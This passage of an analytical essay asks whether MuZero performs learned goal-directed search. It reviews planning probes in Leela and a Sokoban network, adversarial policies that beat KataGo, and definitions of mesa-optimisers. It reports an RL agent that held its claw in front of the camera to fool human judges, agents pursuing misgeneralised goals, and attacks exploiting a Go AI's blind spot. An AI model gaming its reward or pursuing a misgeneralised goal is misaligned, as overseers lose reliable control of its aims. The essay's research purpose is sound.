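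The training target doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on them, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play these moves if the positions had occurred in training. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose.

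With enough search, the complete engine solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more when guided by the final policy than by the policy from the layer before. So a network that has learned to look ahead may still need a search routine to act on what it finds. The same could be true of MuZero, although its search would have to find the right move using learned predictions instead of the rules.

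### Sokoban and thinking time

A chess transformer performs the same amount of computation for every position, so researchers can't test whether it plays better with more time. They can run that test on the DRC, the recurrent network that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban, because it can keep processing the same board.

The Sokoban levels in these experiments have an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets, and the player can push boxes but not pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines a DRC with three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, in steps called ticks. It learned from 250 million moves using rewards alone.

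Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that showing a DRC the first board ten times before it moves improves its solve rate by 4.7%. They found that a trained network also creates such delays itself. At the start of a level, it often walks the player in circles, which gives it more ticks before it commits to a push. They showed that training encourages this behaviour.

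However, extra time could also help a network that only recognises patterns, because each layer combines information from neighbouring squares and needs several ticks to connect distant parts of the board. The benefit of extra time is therefore a reason to look for planning inside the network, but not proof of it.

### Three conditions for planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* sets three conditions that an agent must meet to count as planning:

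- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

This definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment. MuZero meets all three conditions through its search routine, but the DRC has no such routine and would have to meet them through its activations.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers for each are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only determine them after it had finished the level.

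The probes are linear. For each answer k, a probe computes a score from the 32 numbers g that a layer stores for a square, and the answer with the highest score wins:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe learns the vector $w_k$. With five answers, it has only 160 weights, which leaves it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes were far more accurate than probes given the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly improved their accuracy, so the network appears to store its plan for each square at that square.

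When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network built several of these paths at once over successive ticks, extending them forward from boxes and backward from targets. The paper compares this to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. With four choices at each step, searching ten steps forward means considering 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, but two five-step searches that meet in the middle involve only 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048. MuZero's tree search works only forward from the present situation.

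The researchers also made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read from its activations came to predict its later behavior better. This is what we would expect if the network were using the time to improve its plan.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. It is mainly examples in which the network first plans a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer one that works or assigns the boxes to different targets. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but it might instead drop a path just because a wall blocks it, without comparing how well different plans would turn out.

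For the third condition, the researchers changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They added a probe's vector to the activations of a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This always raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on that answer.

The researchers tested this on levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and added an arrow pointing along the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

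| Layer changed | Player's path: probe vectors | Player's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random vectors varied widely between sets. Some vectors may have disturbed the network enough to divert the agent from the short route, regardless of what they represented. But the probe vectors worked better than the random ones in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode.

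The researchers also examined copies of the agent saved every million moves over the first 50 million moves of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This is a correlation, but it connects the plans inside the network to the behaviour that first suggested planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports evidence of planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan and in a non-recurrent network trained on Sokoban. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on one puzzle or on recurrent layers. But the paper leaves open whether an agent of any general design can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

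By the same standard, Leela's network meets only some of the conditions. It represents future moves, and these representations often affect its choice. In the forgotten puzzles, however, they affect the probability of the correct move without determining which move the network plays. There is also limited evidence that the network evaluates the lines it represents, because the experiments mainly trace where information about future moves goes, not how the network evaluates the resulting positions.

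### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a DRC's internal plan predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced those actions. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. They also extended the trained network to much larger puzzles than those it had trained on, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised typical layouts.

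The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues traced such plans to particular channels. A layer stores several numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Many channels, which the researchers call path channels, represent how strongly the network tends toward a move in a given direction, either soon or later in the level.

Together with the weights that extend the stored paths, this is a more complete explanation than anyone has given for Leela's look-ahead. But the mechanism suits Sokoban unusually well, because a Sokoban plan is largely a set of paths between neighbouring squares, and the network's layers pass information between them. Learned planning in Go and many Atari games would need a different mechanism. In Go, the best reply to a move may be on the other side of the board. In many Atari games, the important question is when to act,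 which a map of arrows can't easily represent.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the Sokoban results to test AI research agents. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without providing the published findings or internet access. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the original study's 11 findings. They recovered most of the results from probes but fewer of those from interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This only modestly supports the original conclusions, because Chung co-authored both papers and the language models behind the agents may have encountered the 2025 study in training.

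### Applying these tests to MuZero

The experiments on Leela make it plausible that MuZero's policy network looks a few moves ahead in some board positions, since both networks learn from visit counts. But they don't establish this, because MuZero's networks have a different design and are also trained to support a learned model. AlphaZero is more similar to MuZero, but according to Jenner and colleagues, earlier studies of it examined the network's internal representations without specifically testing for look-ahead.

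Probes would be harder to interpret in MuZero than in Leela. MuZero's latent state has to support policy predictions up to five steps ahead, so it may contain information about good future moves simply because the dynamics function needs it. A probe could read the player's move after next from the latent state even if the policy for the present move didn't depend on that later move. In EfficientZero, the consistency loss adds to this problem.

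To separate these possibilities, researchers could switch off the search routine, change the information about a future move inside the representation function, and measure the effect on the policy for the present move. If the search stayed on, the change would also affect the dynamics function's predictions, and the agent might choose a different move only because its search started from a different state.

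A positive result would also need a comparison with a network of the same design that had not learned from search. The DRC learned to form plans without search results to copy. If MuZero's policy network turned out to look ahead, it might have learned to do so by imitating the search, or because the game rewards look-ahead regardless of the training method.

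## What the search is aimed at

MuZero's search favours actions with a high predicted value. Whether those actions also serve the designers depends on how closely the predictions match the game's rewards and how closely those rewards match what the designers wanted.

### Four meanings of "high value"

"High value" can refer to four things, which the maze with the coin and the chest keeps apart:

| Meaning | What determines it | In the maze |
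|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | What people want the agent to achieve | Reach the chest |
| The reward signal | The numbers the environment pays out | 1 for the coin, 10 for the chest |
| The true expected return | The rewards, the discount factor, chance and the agent's later actions | 8.1 for turning right, with γ = 0.9 |
| The estimate | The trained networks | Any number, such as 0.45 for turning right |

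The search uses only the networks' estimate. Real rewards affect the search only through what the networks learned from them, and the designers' intention appears nowhere in the program.

Designers can reward something other than what they intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw. Its reward came from human judges who watched through a camera, and it learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

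The same can happen in the maze. Suppose the coin no longer ends the game and reappears every two steps. With γ = 0.9, collecting it forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.3, so the chest is still the better choice at 8.1. With γ = 0.99, the coin is worth 50.3 and the chest 9.8, so an agent with perfect estimates would circle the coin and never reach the chest. An agent that hasn't yet learned that the coin comes back might value it at 1 and walk to the chest as intended. Further training would correct that estimate and expose the mistake in the reward.

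The expected return differs from the reward signal because it also depends on the discount factor and on what happens next. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 actions away, or just over a minute of play, counts for only 5% of its full value. Turning right in the maze is worth 8.1 only if the agent then walks on. In Go, a move's value also depends on the opponent, and MuZero learns its values from games against itself.

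The estimate, finally, departs from the true return wherever the networks have too little experience or the learned model predicts the wrong consequences.

### Outcomes or only a score

The search receives a single number as the value of a position. A network might compute that number by representing things a chess player would recognise, such as an exposed king, or it might associate patterns with scores without representing anything of that kind. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network.

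The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Most of the more complex concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the 16,384 activations of one layer. A penalty on large weights forced the probe to use only a small share of the activations. They repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved during training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for each probe. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

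Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth and later layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts began to emerge after about 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. McGrath and colleagues then predicted AlphaZero's value output from the concepts. Early in training, this output depended mainly on each side's pieces, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

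Some of the concepts concern what could happen next, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. Probes could detect this threat, with an accuracy that rose through the layers. Another probe predicted Stockfish's score. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account before any search begins.

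From this, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. The evidence is weaker than for Leela's network, where researchers changed the activations and saw the chosen move change. A probe shows only a correlation, and it might be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. Altering the board to rule this out is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to prevent its capture also exposes the king to check.

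Probes are also limited to the human concepts they are trained to detect. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack, so the network may represent some things that chess players have no name for.

AlphaZero's network therefore seems to compute much about the position before it outputs a score. But the search receives only the score and the policy, so a representation of king safety affects the choice of move only through them. King safety is also better described as evidence about who will win than as a goal of the program. The finding may not carry over to MuZero's imagined states, because they only have to support predictions of rewards, values and policies.

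### A blind spot in Go

The Go program KataGo lost to an opponent of amateur strength, which shows that search can fail when it relies on a badly wrong estimate. KataGo searches with the real rules of Go, so errors in a learned model can't explain its losses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

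The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers changed KataGo's code to prevent such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

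| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the ban on early passes. At 4,096 simulations, it plays much better than the best humans. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, although the last two rows include too few games to tell whether they differ.

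The adversary loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won without computer help in more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues don't fully explain why search fails to correct it sooner, but a possible reason is that search averages the network's estimates. If the network overrates every position that contains the ring, averaging can't remove the error, and the estimate stays wrong until the search reaches the capture. The policy prior can delay the correction further by directing simulations away from the moves that lead to the capture.

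The 99% estimate might be roughly right for a game against another copy of KataGo, which might never play the moves that capture the ring. If so, self-play training would do little to change the estimate.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win a game against a version that used only 32 simulations. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

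Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after KataGo had trained for longer, and also tested two more ambitious repairs. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case convolutional networks had trouble with shapes that stretch across the board.

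| Repair | Simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

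All of these adversaries won by capturing rings of stones, with variations in shape that a human player would handle easily. Another adversary won differently, by getting KataGo to needlessly give away two stones that it then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations.

Each repair worked against the attacks used in training but failed against new ones. The nine rounds still made the program harder to beat, and more search defended it effectively against the separately trained adversary. Because the transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

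MuZero also learns board games through self-play, so it could have similar blind spots, and errors in its learned model might add others. This is an inference, since neither group attacked MuZero. The closest evidence comes from small agents that Unverzagt trained on noughts and crosses. They misjudged positions that their own good play avoided. Even after Unverzagt added random moves to the start of the training games, mixing noise into the policy prior cut bad decisions by a further factor of about 3.6.

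### Keys and chests

KataGo played incompetently in the positions with rings. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was always a good idea. In the tests there were more keys than chests, and the agent skilfully collected many keys, although it had no use for most of them. The reward had been correct throughout, but nobody could have told from the training results whether the agent was after keys or open chests.

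Langosco and colleagues trained this agent by a model-free method, so it had no separate reward predictor to check for the error. Ngo and colleagues therefore consider an agent with a transition model, which predicts the next state, and a reward model, which scores it. A better transition model should help an agent that fails because it predicts the wrong states, but it may make an agent with a consistently wrong reward model more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

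For example, suppose the reward model learned to predict 1 for every key and nothing for chests. In a new maze, one route leads past six keys and no chests, and another past two keys and two chests. The predicted rewards are 6 and 2, but the real ones are 0 and 2. An agent with a perfect transition model always takes the first route and earns 0, while an agent whose transition model is so poor that it picks a route at random earns 1 on average.

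The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the transition model improves while the reward model stays wrong. In MuZero, one network predicts the next latent state and the reward, and further training changes both predictions. If that training includes mazes with spare keys, the real rewards will correct the error. The argument applies best to an agent that has finished learning before it encounters the new situation.

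We can't tell from success rates whether MuZero's failures on new robot tasks are examples of goal misgeneralisation. The agents could predict how the arm would move but had learned their reward predictions on other tasks, so the arm may have been competently carrying out an old task or just moving aimlessly. To find out, researchers would have to check which outcomes the agent reached and whether its reward model had predicted high rewards for them.

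### Replacing the reward predictor

A thought experiment can show where a trained agent stores its goal. If we replaced its reward predictor with one for a different task and left everything else the same, would its behaviour change at once?

PlaNet, a model-based agent from 2018, should change course immediately. As Ngo and colleagues describe it, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps H:

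$$\text{score} = \hat r_{t+1} + \hat r_{t+2} + \cdots + \hat r_{t+H}$$

PlaNet refines its action sequences toward those with high scores. It has no value network, so replacing its reward predictor makes every score reflect the new task. But without a value network, it ignores any reward beyond its planning horizon of H steps.

MuZero's search also relies on the value and policy networks, which learned from the old rewards. Suppose the new predictor gives 5 for the coin and 0 for the chest, so the agent should now turn left. The value network still gives the two corridor cells values of 9 and 10, and the policy prior still gives turning right a probability of 0.99.

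The first two simulations go right, stop in the corridor, and each return 8.1 because of the old values. The third reaches the chest and returns 0, as do all later ones on that side. The average for turning right falls to 0.32 after 50 simulations. But turning left has a low prior, and the search doesn't try the coin until simulation 112, so after 50 simulations MuZero still turns right, toward an empty chest. After 800, it has 111 visits on the right and 689 on the left, and will usually take the coin. This calculation divides values by 10 for the pUCT formula, leaves out the random noise, and assumes that the agent can't turn back in the corridor.

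If the corridor were too long for the search to reach the chest, every estimate for turning right would depend on the old value network, and additional simulations would still favor the old route. The value network lets MuZero take distant rewards into account, but its estimates reflect the rewards the agent was trained on. The same reasoning applies to EfficientZero, which predicts sums of rewards but also relies on a value network and a policy prior.

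These predictions are inferences from how the programs work. Experiments on changed rewards provide a partial check.

### Experiments with changed rewards

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, trained agents in environments with two end points, T1 worth 4 and T2 worth 2. They then lowered the reward at T1 to 1 and let the agents practise only in a small area around it, which they couldn't leave without reaching T1. An agent that plans well should now head for T2 from almost anywhere else, without having to visit those places again.

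To measure how far an agent fell short, the researchers then let it train in the whole environment and tested it at regular intervals:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here f is the share of test runs that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that adapts perfectly has a regret of 0. If half the runs fail in each of ten tests spaced 200 steps apart, the regret is 1,000.

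In a version of Mountain Car, MuZero's regret was 2,240 with the best settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, so MuZero adapted faster. It still needed new experience of the rest of the environment. With less noise mixed into the policy prior, its regret rose to 5,930, which fits the idea that the prior keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. However, raising the noise above the best setting also increased regret. Using 100 simulations instead of 50 made little difference. Reaching an end point took 80 to 120 steps, so most of these searches probably ended in states whose values still reflected the old reward.

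PlaNet couldn't solve this task even before the change, probably because the end points were too far away for it. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy on imagined experience, on a simulated arm with two targets (*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, 2022). Neither agent adapted.

This doesn't refute the prediction that PlaNet would change course, because PlaNet's reward predictor had to learn the new reward from experience and got it wrong. Wan and colleagues show the problem in detail for DreamerV2 and report similar results for PlaNet. When the agents kept their old experience, the reward model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers deleted that experience, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

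DreamerV2 is thus an example of a model-based agent that learns its behaviour from a wrong reward model. The error came from outdated or missing data, whereas the agent with the keys had learned the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Wan and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the transition model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a better one would have made the problem worse.

Their simplest experiment is closer to the thought experiment about MuZero. In a small grid, they compared two agents that learned the same kind of one-step model in tables, without neural networks. One used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states across the grid, and it switched to T2. The other updated only the value of its current state, so its values for the rest of the grid did not change while it practiced near T1, and it failed to adapt. In the tests it mostly moved back and forth and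 earned nothing, while a model-free agent kept walking to T1 for a reward of 1.

Wan and colleagues believe the same problem partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero also computes value targets only for states it has visited. MuZero Reanalyze might not avoid the problem, since it searches old positions again but keeps the originally recorded rewards.

A direct test would be to freeze a trained MuZero, replace only its reward predictions, and vary the rest of the search. If the old value network is the main obstacle to adapting, the agent should adapt once the search can reach the new rewards without relying on that network. If the policy prior is the main obstacle, giving all actions equal priors should be enough for the agent to adapt.

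## Whether this counts as learned goal-directed search

"Learned goal-directed search" can mean a search procedure that the agent learned in training, or a search for outcomes that it learned to favour, even if programmers wrote the procedure. MuZero's programmers wrote its search procedure, while its networks learned which outcomes to rate highly. Researchers also define goal-directedness in several ways, and MuZero meets only some of their definitions.

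### Definitions based on internal structure

Ngo and colleagues say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. "Policy" here covers everything that produces the action, including any search routine. In an endnote, they extend the idea to agents that judge plans with a learned value function, as MuZero does. A network without a search routine also qualifies if its weights and activations represent outcomes, predictions and plans.

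Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a narrower definition, under which an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone can't make a system an optimiser under this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but only because a designer searched through possible caps, so the cap isn't an optimiser because it does no searching itself.

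Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser because it searches for network weights that perform well. If it finds a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. That search may have a different objective from the one used in training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and said that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define.

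In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objects that the definition leaves out powerful systems that never compare options. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on it before making the one choice that counts. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every decision along it counts. A heat-seeking missile is a control process that may track its target with a simple model and compute its course from a formula, without any search. A chess program combines the two, since it plays one real game but selects each move by searching.

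MuZero also combines selection and control. Its pUCT rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, which Demski treats as control because every trial has real consequences. MuZero's search is selection, since its simulated moves have no such consequences. Demski adds that this kind of search can do only as well as its model allows.

### Definitions based on behaviour

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A stone of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

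Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that tries to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that tries to go left finds it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent.

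By this test, a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A frozen MuZero should not count as an agent either, although it searches. Suppose someone swaps the controls in the maze, so that "right" now leads to the coin. The model still predicts that "right" leads to the corridor, and a longer search would not fix this. But unlike the policy network alone, MuZero has a separate model that programmers could correct, and a long enough search would then find the new route to the chest.

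MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that gives degrees instead of a yes or no. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

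U is the goal under test, written as a utility function. D is a decision, |D| the number of options, and $s_D$ what the agent knows when it decides. The comparison policies π′ each reach some level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, they have the form

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\big)$$

where a larger β means a stronger preference for high utility. MEG therefore measures how much better the assumed goal predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

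If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best comparison policy predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In the maze, an agent that turns right 99% of the time has a MEG of 0.64 with respect to reaching the chest, whether it runs 800 simulations or only its policy network. An agent that always turns left also has a MEG of 0.69, because consistently avoiding an outcome scores as high as consistently seeking it.

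The comparison policy has the same form as Gumbel MuZero's training target when every action has the same prior and σ is linear. By design, we should therefore be able to predict the agent's behaviour well by assuming that it maximises its own predicted values. Assuming that it maximises the real score may work less well, depending on how accurate those values are.

MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that an agent has a goal, so a low MEG does not prove that it has none. MuZero scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so its MEG with respect to the game's score would probably be close to 0, even though it ran the same search as in every other game. MEG also applies only to the situations in which researchers observe the agent, and it depends on which outcomes they choose to test.

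Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse's run to a piece of cheese is consistent with the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or not being hungry. They say the same problem affects methods that examine a network's internals, such as Xu and Rivera's classifier, which was trained to tell goal-directed networks from others by their activations. Someone still has to decide which networks count as goal-directed examples. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

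One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They trained agents to reach a goal area in a small grid and then made the area larger. The agents' MEG with respect to the rewarded goal fell, because reaching a large area is weak evidence of aiming for it. MEG stayed higher when an algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agents always went to the nearest squares, which fitted a narrower goal than the rewarded one.

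This is a serious problem for naming an agent's goal. It matters less for whether MuZero searches, because we can see the search in its code. Networks without a search routine have no such code, so researchers have to choose which plans and outcomes to look for.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the main criteria to two complete agents and three networks that choose actions without a search routine.

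| System | Compares options | Predicts consequences | Explicit objective | Training produced the search | Result drives the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MuZero agent | Yes | Yes, with a learned model | Yes, predicted rewards and values | No | Yes |
| EfficientZero | Yes | Yes, with a learned model | Yes, predicted reward sums and values | No | Yes |
| MuZero's policy network alone | Unknown | Unknown | None that chooses the action | Unknown whether it searches | Unknown |
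| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Some evidence | Yes, for paths of the player and boxes | Not found | Yes, if its planning counts as search | Yes |
| Leela's chess network alone | Limited evidence | Yes, for some lines of play | None known to choose the move | Yes, if its look-ahead counts as search | Often |

EfficientZero gets the same answers as MuZero, because its changes affect how the networks learn and programmers still wrote the search.

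The complete MuZero agent and EfficientZero are optimisers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The Sokoban and chess networks might be mesa-optimisers, but researchers haven't found an explicit objective that either network uses to score its plans. Ngo and colleagues' broader definition fits the Sokoban agent better, because its plans concern where boxes will go and changing those plans changes what it does. The definition fits Leela's chess network less well, because that network doesn't consistently act on its look-ahead.

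### The argument from MuZero

People who cite MuZero as evidence that training produces goal-directed search need four premises:

1. MuZero chooses its actions by searching for high predicted value.
2. A search for high predicted value is directed at a goal.
3. Training produced this search.
4. What happened in MuZero's training is likely to happen in ordinary training too.

The first premise is true by design, though the search also gives some weight to the policy prior. The complete agent uses the search's visit counts to select every move, so the search causes the action even when the policy network alone would have chosen the same one. That holds even if, as critics can object, search during play often adds little.

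Search shaped the policy network during training, so the network's good moves come from planning even when no search runs, and in Sokoban this effect was large. But this shows only that a planner trained the network. Like the bottle cap, the network could be the product of a search without performing one itself.

### A value estimate as a goal

MuZero's value network is trained to predict future reward, so one could object to the second premise on the grounds that a value estimate is a prediction, not a goal. But the search uses that prediction as an objective. If someone raised the value estimate for one branch and left every other prediction unchanged, the search would run more simulations there. That seems enough for the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require.

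Ngo and colleagues require more, because they define a goal as a set of outcomes. They say PlaNet's reward model represents goals if it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. The same uncertainty applies to MuZero. They also mention a stricter definition, which would require a reward, value or utility function over high-level outcomes, but they do not use it because it is hard to specify what would qualify.

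A value network gives each state a single number, which may not show what goal the agent has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the value network could learn either. To tell which it learned, researchers would have to show the agent a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, then compare the value estimates for the two.

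Behaviour in the original mazes can't show whether standing on the chest's square is the agent's goal or only a means to the chest's 10 points. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. An agent that consistently collects the points will therefore seem at least as strongly directed at standing on the square as at the points themselves.

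MuZero's training rules out some wrong objectives that could survive in a network trained only on its score. Suppose an agent can't turn back in the corridor, and its reward network predicts 10 for the last corridor cell and 0 for the chest. The agent will still walk down the corridor to the chest and get the full score, so training on the score alone would not correct the mistaken prediction. MuZero's training would correct it because it compares each predicted reward with the reward received. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage of combining a hard-coded search with a model trained to predict reward, but they warn that the model's predictions may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

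### Who wrote the search

The third premise, which concerns where the search came from, is false for the search routine. Defenders of the argument can reply that Ngo and colleagues' definition concerns how an agent selects its behaviour, regardless of who wrote the code, and that training produced the model and the objective. This reply is a good defence of the claim that MuZero engages in goal-directed search, but it doesn't make the third premise true.

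Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, TreeQN, an agent that computes its action values by running a tree search over learned latent states. They call it an optimiser by design and say that a network could conceivably learn a similar algorithm. Their usage isn't entirely consistent, because they later apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to a system with hard-coded search and a learned reward model, a design close to MuZero's. On that looser usage, MuZero would also be a mesa-optimiser, but the term would no longer imply that training had produced the search.

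A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent when it is considered together with the process that created it. MuZero's search similarly gets some of its direction from its programmers, who designed it to compare future positions because they knew this helps win games. Training then taught the networks which positions to expect and how to rate them.

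### From MuZero to ordinary training

MuZero gives little support to the fourth premise either. DeepMind built a planner and trained its parts, so MuZero can't show whether training would have produced a planner in a network designed without one. It does support a different claim by Ngo and colleagues, that developers will increasingly choose designs capable of planning because planning makes efficient use of limited data. EfficientZero is a less clear example of this than it seemed in 2021, because BBF later succeeded without search.

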